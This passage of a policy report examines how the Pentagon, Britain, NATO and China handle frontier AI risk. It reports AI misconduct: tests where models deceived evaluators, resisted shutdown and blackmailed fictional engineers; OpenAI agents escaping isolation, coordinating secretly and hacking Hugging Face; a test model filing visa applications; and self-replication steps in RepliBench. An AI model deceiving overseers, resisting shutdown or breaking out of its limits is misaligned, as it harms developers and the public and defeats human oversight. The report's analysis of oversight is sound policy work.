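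The signatories offered a judgement rather than evidence. Wasinger and Yang (2026) point out in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that developers and independent researchers have since published controlled tests in which models tried to deceive evaluators, resist shutdown and blackmail fictional engineers. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, which made it harder for sceptics to dismiss such behaviour as the product of tests designed to provoke it.

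### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while the company was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

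Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, drew a more alarming conclusion in a series of lectures in November. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, because the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

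Christiano acknowledged that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those are large differences, so the attack is weak evidence that models will seek power over people. It is much stronger evidence that agents can coordinate, get past their limits and do damage that nobody at the developer intended.

Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, produced most of the public account of the attack. None is a defence body. A defence agency may have helped in secret, but the NSA's clearest public response came in October, when it helped write the voluntary practices on control incidents.

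After the attack and similar breaches by Anthropic's models, the White House met with AI companies in August to discuss its framework for vetting models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft and several smaller companies attended alongside the best-known developers. The companies, but not the public, could therefore comment on the rules for testing the companies' own models.

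### Calls to slow down and a voluntary accord

Pressure to slow down then came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The Pentagon's public contribution to this debate was Cameron Stanley's rejection of a slowdown.

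By mid-November OpenAI had what Zvi, in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded" evaluators. The same issue lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the calls for restraint had not stopped releases. Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, however, because a company can slow its research while finishing models it has already trained.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported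 that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies accepted dates for some of this work. By 31 December they are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. They promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee's first review by then.

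The planned controls address the kind of failure that happened in July. How effective the auditors will be depends on what they can examine and whether they can publish criticism. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace one that causes trouble. The Pentagon is not a party to the accord. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead the work to implement it.

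### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put Clayton in charge, and the other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and securities regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the force must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

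Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

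The last of those topics means that an official study will cover loss of control, or something close to it, but the Pentagon will not run the study. David Sacks, who reportedly objected to Trump's June order on testing frontier models, will lead it, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, where his job is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Apart from the NSA's testing, this is the most direct role in managing frontier risk that a senior Pentagon official is publicly known to hold. He received it less than a month after dismissing talk of human extinction as a "doom loop". He can do the job well without fearing extinction, because someone worried only about hackers would also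 want prompt reports.

The system's value will depend on details that Michael has yet to publish. Suppose an agent under test reaches an outside server for ten minutes before engineers stop it, and does no damage. Its developer could report the event within an hour, wait until it understood the cause, or decide that nothing reportable had happened. Michael's protocols would have to specify whether and when the developer must report, and to whom in the government.

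They would also have to address whether a report can start an investigation of the company that sent it. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the AI task force that the Justice Department has since announced. A company that fears prosecution may tell the government less. The force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, so it is unclear how they would punish companies that fail to report. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

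Two other proposals would divide responsibility differently. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). A bipartisan Senate bill would require the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The department would then have its own source of information about the models it uses, but not about companies that do no business with it.

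### What the 2025 agreements contain

The department already receives information about risk from AI companies under agreements it made in 2025. That July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI agents for military work, and praised the companies' efforts to address the "benefits and risks" of frontier AI.

The announcement gave few details of what else the companies would do. More appear in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing the government. Many pages are heavily redacted. Under all four agreements, the companies undertook to:

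- brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop;
- comment on the department's strategies for adopting frontier AI;
- take part in tabletop exercises, in which engineers and policy experts play through an imagined situation with officials;
- carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises".

The department may in turn give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief the department on how adversaries use AI. The Pentagon has had its own principles for responsible AI since 2020, but it may well have needed engineers who could explain how to apply them to a large language model.

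The government later expanded the agreements but redacted the descriptions of the additions. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands and other military units. It also has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements covering classified networks.

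Two other documents show the department asking OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals of military requests. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such term.

### What risk forecasting is

Risk forecasting means predicting what the next models will be able to do and what could go wrong as a result. Threat ideation means thinking up ways someone might use those abilities to cause harm. The reason given in the contracts for both is that the companies have "a clear vision of the next wave" of frontier AI and can help the department avoid strategic surprise.

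For example, a company might notice that a model still in training can find flaws in the software that controls fuel pumps, and forecast that rivals will have similar models within six months. Its staff and military officers could then work out how an enemy might use such a model to cut off an airbase's fuel, and what the base would need to fix first. The department would gain several months to prepare.

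The published material does not show how the companies make their forecasts or whether any have proved right. It is also unclear how much the forecasts cover loss of control. The contracts refer broadly to risks from "near-term frontier AI models or features", which could include an agent that evades its operators. But Anthropic, in announcing its award, said the work would help anticipate "adversarial uses of AI", which describes misuse.

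Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have emphasised risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative existential dangers. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

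The companies' forecasts are still worth requesting despite the conflict of interest, but the department has reason to check them. It could ask each company for the probability of specific events, such as its next model completing a particular cyberattack without help, and compare the answers with later test results. Officials could then see which companies repeatedly exaggerated or understated the danger. No public information shows whether the CDAO does this.

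The department also has fewer sources of forecasts than it planned. DefenseScoop reported that work under OpenAI's original award was due to finish in July 2026, and the Pentagon has been removing Anthropic's products since February. If Anthropic's forecasting stopped with its other work, the department lost forecasts from the company that developed Mythos.

### People who move between the Pentagon and AI companies

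Officials who leave the Pentagon for AI companies also take their knowledge with them. Joe Larson, a former senior Pentagon official, is now a vice president at OpenAI. Savage Minds quotes him describing ChatGPT Mil, the company's product on GenAI.mil, as combining "powerful tools with clear safeguards". Caroline Zier, who now leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, spent more than 15 years in defence policy, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense. Broadband Breakfast listed her as a speaker at a December event on AI and catastrophic risk. Savan Kong, the Pentagon's first chief experience officer, now runs an AI start-up. He told Vincent that the department should disclose who runs its main AI programmes.

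Others have moved from the industry into the department. Emil Michael was an executive at Uber. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir;
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta;
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI;
- Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI.

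The four advise the Army on technology part-time. An officer who needs to know what a model can do could learn a lot from Weil or McGrew. But Palantir built the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, so the Army has to keep Sankar's advice separate from his company's sales.

Most of these people work on strategy, products or adoption. Experts in keeping models under control have had a clearer route into the Commerce Department than into the Pentagon. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at what is now CAISI from 2024 to 2026. He still advises the centre, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The Pentagon could consult him through its work with CAISI, but no one with a similar background is publicly known to hold a senior Pentagon post.

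People who move between government and industry don't necessarily favour a former or future employer, and their experience can be useful. Zier presumably knows better than most OpenAI staff what a defence secretary needs to hear. The greater risk may be that officials and companies come to share assumptions. If all the department's advisers have spent years selling or buying AI, few may ask whether a task needs it.

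### RAND's five problems

Some outside analysis comes from organisations that do not sell AI models, such as RAND, a research non-profit that has worked for the US military since the 1940s. In 2025 two RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre held several leadership posts in the Pentagon before he joined RAND, where he directs the division that studies global and emerging risks.

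He and Predd did not predict when AGI would arrive, or whether it ever would. They set out five problems that it could create. The table pairs each with the closest defence work described in public:

| Problem | What could happen | Closest known defence work |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country suddenly gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that prevents any reply | NSA trials of Mythos |
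| Systemic shifts in power | AGI changes the economic or military basis of national strength | The January 2026 AI strategy |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | A model guides an untrained person through making a pathogen | The task force with CAISI |
| Artificial entities with agency | AI systems act so independently that they become players in world affairs | The October 2026 practices on control incidents |
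| Instability | Fear of a rival's progress leads countries to race or to attack first | The policy of human control over nuclear decisions |

The fourth problem includes loss of control. The practices listed beside it address only a small part of what Mitre and Predd meant by the problem.

Mitre's main argument is that solving one of the problems can make another worse. He told RAND that a moratorium on AGI, until people were certain they could control it, would deal with "a rogue AI getting out of the box". But it might let China race ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. A government that considered only one of these risks might reject the moratorium or accept it too quickly.

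His practical advice in 2025 was less dramatic. He wanted leaders to understand what current models can do, and he suggested giving the best ones to military cyber operators so they could learn the models' strengths and limits. The NSA's trials of Mythos are close to what he recommended, though nothing shows that his paper prompted them.

The paper is useful to defence readers because it describes frontier risk in terms they already use, such as deterrence, surprise and the balance of power. It is only partly an outside view, because RAND runs research centres that the Pentagon funds and Mitre has served in the department. He has less reason than an AI company to exaggerate the power of a particular model, but he lacks a company's access to unreleased models.

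### Do the companies gain from alarm?

Companies can benefit from warning about their own products. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Such warnings may also encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot, and may persuade the Pentagon that it must have the model before China builds one like it.

Pentagon revenue is probably not the main motive. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* puts Anthropic's projected 2026 revenue at $18 billion. If the department had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have supplied about 0.6% of that revenue. Influence over future rules could be worth much more, so the suspicion is stronger when a company warns about distant dangers and also proposes the regulations.

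Some disclosures are plainly unwelcome to the companies that make them. It is hard to see what OpenAI gained by admitting that its agents had attacked another business, although Hugging Face had already revealed the breach and OpenAI could have hidden only its own role.

The companies' defenders reply that only the developers can examine a model before its release. They are mostly right about access. A developer can monitor a model during training, inspect its internal workings and run thousands of tests, while outsiders see only what the developer shares. Even the government's early access under Trump's June order requires the developer's consent.

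But a company with access can still miss a problem or misjudge it. In July the victim detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. METR was then able to analyse the agents' behaviour, which shows that independent investigators can do this work if a company gives them access. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to get its data from developers and have someone else assess it.

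The Pentagon may not be in a strong position to insist on this, because a customer that struggles to replace one supplier will hesitate to accuse the next of hiding a risk. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace the department's dependence on AI companies to decades of privatisation in military technology. Writing eight months after the break with Anthropic, they found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude.

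Contract terms are a weak remedy for this dependence. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) argues that companies tried to limit military use through their own policies because the government lacked clear institutions for the task. The same reasoning applies to information about risk. A clause requiring a company to supply forecasts will not help much if no government body can check them.

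### What the debate owes to defence money

The Pentagon has arguably contributed more than this account suggests, because it paid for some of the science. In the late 1970s and 1980s the Air Force helped to fund Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Developers now use the method to train frontier models, and Christiano's central worry is that this training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

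DARPA has also paid for research closer to safety. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, funded university teams to develop models whose decisions people could understand. That aim overlaps with interpretability, which safety researchers hope will reveal whether a model is deceiving them.

The Air Force funded Barto and Sutton's work, but the warnings about it came from later researchers. Some of the people who warned about AI had deliberately avoided ties to the military. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then paid for most American AI research.

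The department's more distinctive contribution is its knowledge of threats. Under the 2025 agreements, its briefings can "inform development / release of technologies" by the companies. If intelligence officers learned that a hostile group was trying to grow a particular pathogen, they could tell a developer, which could test whether its next model would help. No AI company could learn about the group by studying its own model. The department has no such advantage on loss of control, because the behaviour appears first in the companies' own tests.

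## How do other countries' defence establishments compare?

The British, NATO and Chinese defence establishments also leave most public work on frontier risk to civilians. Their positions on reliable military AI resemble the Pentagon's, but none has a publicly known role like the NSA's in designating frontier models. The evidence is much better for Britain, which publishes its rules and some of its progress, than for China, where outsiders mostly see what the authorities have approved.

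### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted five principles for AI in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A civilian technology-ethics unit in government developed them with the ministry, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The Pentagon had asked an outside panel for its principles. British policy also rules out lethal force without "context-appropriate human involvement", but neither that standard nor the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets a minimum.

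The UK Ministry of Defence then issued a binding directive in November 2024, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires the ministry to follow the five principles when developing and using AI, and covers safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons.

Britain also seems to have done better at filling responsible AI posts. Each major organisation in the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But this comes from the ministry's own report, and the officers may have little time or money for the job. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the ministry's outside ethics panel heard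 that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to cover training and technical assurance. The Pentagon's vacancies are public because independent auditors looked for them, so closer scrutiny may partly explain why its record looks worse.

In Britain, frontier models are tested by the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and they study loss of control over AI. In 2025 they published RepliBench, a set of tests much broader than the NSA's cyber benchmark. It breaks self-replication into steps, such as obtaining a model's weights, buying computing power and keeping the copy running. A model that passes every step might be able to copy itself beyond its developer's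 reach.

When the government renamed the institute, it announced that the institute would work on risks from frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the MoD's research arm. The MoD can therefore contribute knowledge of weapons and learn from the tests, while a civilian department stays in charge. The institute still depends on companies for access to unreleased models, which the White House has reportedly pressed them to delay.

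Some of the contrast with the Pentagon comes from how each country organises its government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, but its British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the Foreign Secretary. If GCHQ ran the same cyber tests as the NSA, they would not count as Ministry of Defence work.

### NATO

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, they are close to the five the Pentagon had adopted 20 months earlier. A Data and AI Review Board, set up in 2022, helps members apply NATO's principles.

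NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to account for generative AI. It now calls for a shared network of facilities and methods for testing military AI, and for protection against adversaries who use AI, for example to spread disinformation. Shared testing could give allies a reason to trust software they have never tested themselves, such as when a British drone sends targets to a Polish command post.

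The main aims of NATO's AI strategy are adoption, interoperability and defence against hostile use. Preventing models from escaping their operators' control is not among them. NATO neither builds nor regulates frontier models, so it has less reason than a national government to study them. But it does buy software that can include them. In 2025 it acquired a version of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, so the reliability of American commercial models now concerns NATO too.

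### China

China officially supports human control of military AI. In a December 2021 position paper, its diplomats called on countries to keep weapons under human control and make sure people can stop them at any time. President Xi has since applied the phrase to AI as a whole, saying at the White House in September 2026 that the US and China should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

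China's commitment on weapons is limited. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to evolve by learning. The ban would not cover a drone that picks its own targets if an officer could still recall it, and few armies would want a drone they couldn't recall.

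People's Liberation Army (PLA) writers often worry about whether AI will work. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. The writers of those articles complained of poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing, and some doubted that commanders could trust the systems. In July 2025, three writers in the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and expose their users to legal charges.

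These fears are mostly about unreliable tools, and they exist alongside a strong desire for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He expects fatal AI mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Many of the American practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology shared his concern about speed.

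Published texts are a poor measure of what Chinese officers believe. Editors at a military newspaper won't print attacks on policies the leadership has endorsed, but they may welcome complaints about technical weakness, which support requests for money and reform. Many authors are researchers at military academies rather than commanders, and some draw heavily on American debates. The articles show that educated people in the PLA know about these problems and can discuss them openly, but not how many officers agree or what the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has decided.

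Chinese work on loss of control is easier to find in civilian documents than in military ones. In September 2024 a national standards committee under the internet regulator published an AI safety framework that discussed systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. Any similar PLA study could well be secret.

### Where defence ministries meet

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, through the State Department. Nearly 60 states, but not China, have endorsed it. They commit to testing AI within well-defined uses, training operators, having senior officials oversee high-consequence applications and keeping the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and largely extends the Pentagon's principles to other armed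 forces. A draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that passage before other states endorsed the final text in November 2023.

Foreign and defence ministries both take part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. Spain's foreign and defence ministries jointly organised the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026).

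Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 outcome document. At least one of them had supported every earlier one, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. At the close, 35 of the 85 states attending had signed, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn. By July the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 states, well below the more than 60 that endorsed the 2024 text. The list includes Britain and 23 other NATO members, but not the United States or seven others, among them Poland and the three Baltic states.

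Endorsing the text would have required little change from the Pentagon. The text's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing and sharing information on oversight "where consistent with national security". Directive 3000.09 already requires much of this. The American refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the department tests weapons. It fits better with Trump's opposition to what he calls "globalist regulation".

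The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group has met since 2017. Diplomats lead the talks, and many delegations include military advisers. The United States, China and Russia all take part. The group works by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

| Forum | United States | China | Does it cover frontier risk? |
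|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Launched it | Has not endorsed it | Only in AI that armed forces use |
| REAIM summit text (2026) | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Only in AI that armed forces use |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Takes part | Takes part | No, weapons only |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Treasury leads | Trade officials lead | Yes |

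Governments abroad divide the subject much as Washington does, with defence officials discussing military AI and civilians discussing frontier models. The three forums with the clearest role for defence ministries would not cover an AI agent that escaped from a company's test environment. Governments have discussed that danger elsewhere, beginning with the AI Safety Summit that Britain's science department organised at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models.

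### American and Chinese contacts

Diplomats and civilian technology officials also dominated the first intergovernmental US–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already US policy, but China had not publicly committed to it before. The commitment covers the decision but not the warnings and analysis that precede it, and the leaders did not agree on a way to verify it.

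The 2026 talks between the US and China deal more directly with frontier models, but they grew out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of an existing series of economic talks. After Trump met Xi in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from both governments, except that the US statement uses the term "super intelligence".

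Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Evan Medeiros, the former American official, thinks China is interested because it is behind. Both could be partly right, since each government may worry about what the other's next model can do.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, arranged it with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Public accounts mention no defence official from either country, though defence officials could still have a role behind the scenes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not announced who will staff the incident channel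 or what counts as an incident.

The absence of officers could matter if an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese military supply network at night. The officers on duty would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A warning that reached a trade official in Beijing the next morning might come too late.

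Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger for an alert. He added that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Emil Michael's committee is designing reporting protocols for American companies, so the Pentagon may supply part of the domestic system the channel needs even if it never joins the talks.

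Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he gave two versions of the agreement in one sentence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If a general ordered an offensive and a swarm of drones then chose each target, the operation would satisfy the second version but not the first.

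VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only the more general point that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now the agreement rests on one American official's description of a conversation, so it is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

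Before the summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both governments had promised another session in November, but news outlets do not appear to have reported one separate from the leaders' meeting.

### Is the Pentagon unusual?

Like the Pentagon, the British and Chinese militaries leave much of frontier AI risk to others. Britain assigns the testing of frontier models to its science department, and China's public AI rules come from civilian regulators. In all three countries, the military's published work concentrates on whether its own systems are reliable.

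If anything, the Pentagon has more formal duties on frontier AI than its counterparts abroad are publicly known to have, given the NSA's benchmarking, Michael's committee and the AGI planning that Congress ordered. This is partly because the NSA belongs to the department, and partly because most frontier developers are American and a British or Polish defence minister has much less influence over them.

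The Pentagon stands out mainly for its public attitude. Britain endorsed the 2026 principles on military AI and the United States did not. Hegseth has also stressed speed more strongly than the British MoD, whose 2024 directive promises to adopt AI quickly but also "safely and responsibly". China's leaders talk about human control more readily than Trump's officials do, but outsiders cannot check whether the PLA acts on it.

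The Pentagon's reliance on civilians to test for frontier risk is normal, and it is sensible if they have the means to deal with that risk. But the American testers are poorly funded. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its institute. CAISI, the American equivalent, has only $10 million a year, even though most of the companies it tests are American.

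## What shapes the Pentagon's approach to AI risk?

The Pentagon tends to treat safety as reliability in a given mission, and this best explains which AI risks it works on. Its political leaders have more influence over how much delay it will accept to reduce those risks. Rivalry with China helps explain why two administrations refused to slow down, but not why the second was much more eager to remove checks. The department has not yet announced any large change in response to the 2026 accidents with the military's own AI.

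### One rival, two administrations

No one can observe how the Pentagon would have approached AI risk in the 2020s if China had been friendlier. The closest substitute is to compare the Biden years with 2025 and 2026, under President Trump. China was the main rival throughout, and the department kept most of its written rules while its political leaders changed.

| | 2021–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
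| Main rival | China | China |
| Slowing frontier AI | Officials refused | Officials refused |
| Main safety question | Does military AI work as commanders intend? | The same |
| Responsible AI rules | Hicks issued the tenets and revised Directive 3000.09 | Hegseth kept them but put speed first |
| Independent operational testing | No comparable cut | Hegseth cut the staff by about half |
| International principles | The US launched the Political Declaration | The US did not endorse the 2026 summit text |
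| Unreleased frontier models | Voluntary tests, with a civilian institute as main contact | Voluntary tests, with the NSA setting the threshold |

The comparison is useful, but leadership was not the only thing that changed. Frontier models improved enormously between the two periods, and the United States went to war with Iran. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model that alarmed Washington. Any of these events might have changed the department's behaviour even under the previous leaders.

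### Rivalry with China

A military that expects its opponent to get better weapons first may accept more accidents to avoid falling behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this incentive in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. The winner's level of safety, s, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. With two teams that know nothing about either side's ability, each does best by choosing:

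s = μ / 2e, up to a maximum of 1

Here μ is how widely the teams' abilities might vary, compared with the speed a team would gain by giving up all safety. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds its rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If μ and e are both 1, each team accepts a 50% chance of disaster, but if e falls to 0.5, neither team gives up any safety.

The model fits AI companies better than the Pentagon, which buys frontier AI instead of building it. But an armed service has a similar incentive when it decides how long to test a new system. If this explanation is right, the department's caution should vary with the Chinese threat, whoever is president.

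Officials talk as if China drives their decisions. In 2023, Sherman gave much the same reason for refusing a pause as Stanley did in 2026, under a different president. The Chinese military's interest in AI is real. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was testing AI for uses including unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and ship tracking, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Beijing can also bring civilian AI companies directly into its military plans, as The Cipher Brief notes, while the Pentagon has to negotiate with its suppliers.

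But fear of China doesn't explain the specific changes made in 2025. When Hegseth halved the operational testing office, he argued that it duplicated other work and that the cut would save money. Rivalry could equally justify more testing, because a targeting system that fails in its first battle with China is worse than one that arrives six months late. Biden's officials competed with China while agreeing with it that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the study of PLA requests, likewise recommends both countering Chinese military AI and talking to Beijing about using military AI responsibly.

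The race may also be less close than officials suggest. Analysts think China is choosing its military AI projects carefully and does not expect to match the United States soon, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). That weakens the case for haste, but officials may still be sincere, since leaders can act on an exaggerated fear.

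Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, made a similar distinction in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that spending on military AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that countries might still cut corners on testing because they feared one another. The $58.5 billion request for 2027 has weakened his argument about spending, but his warning about testing fits the January 2026 strategy.

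### Safety as reliability in a mission

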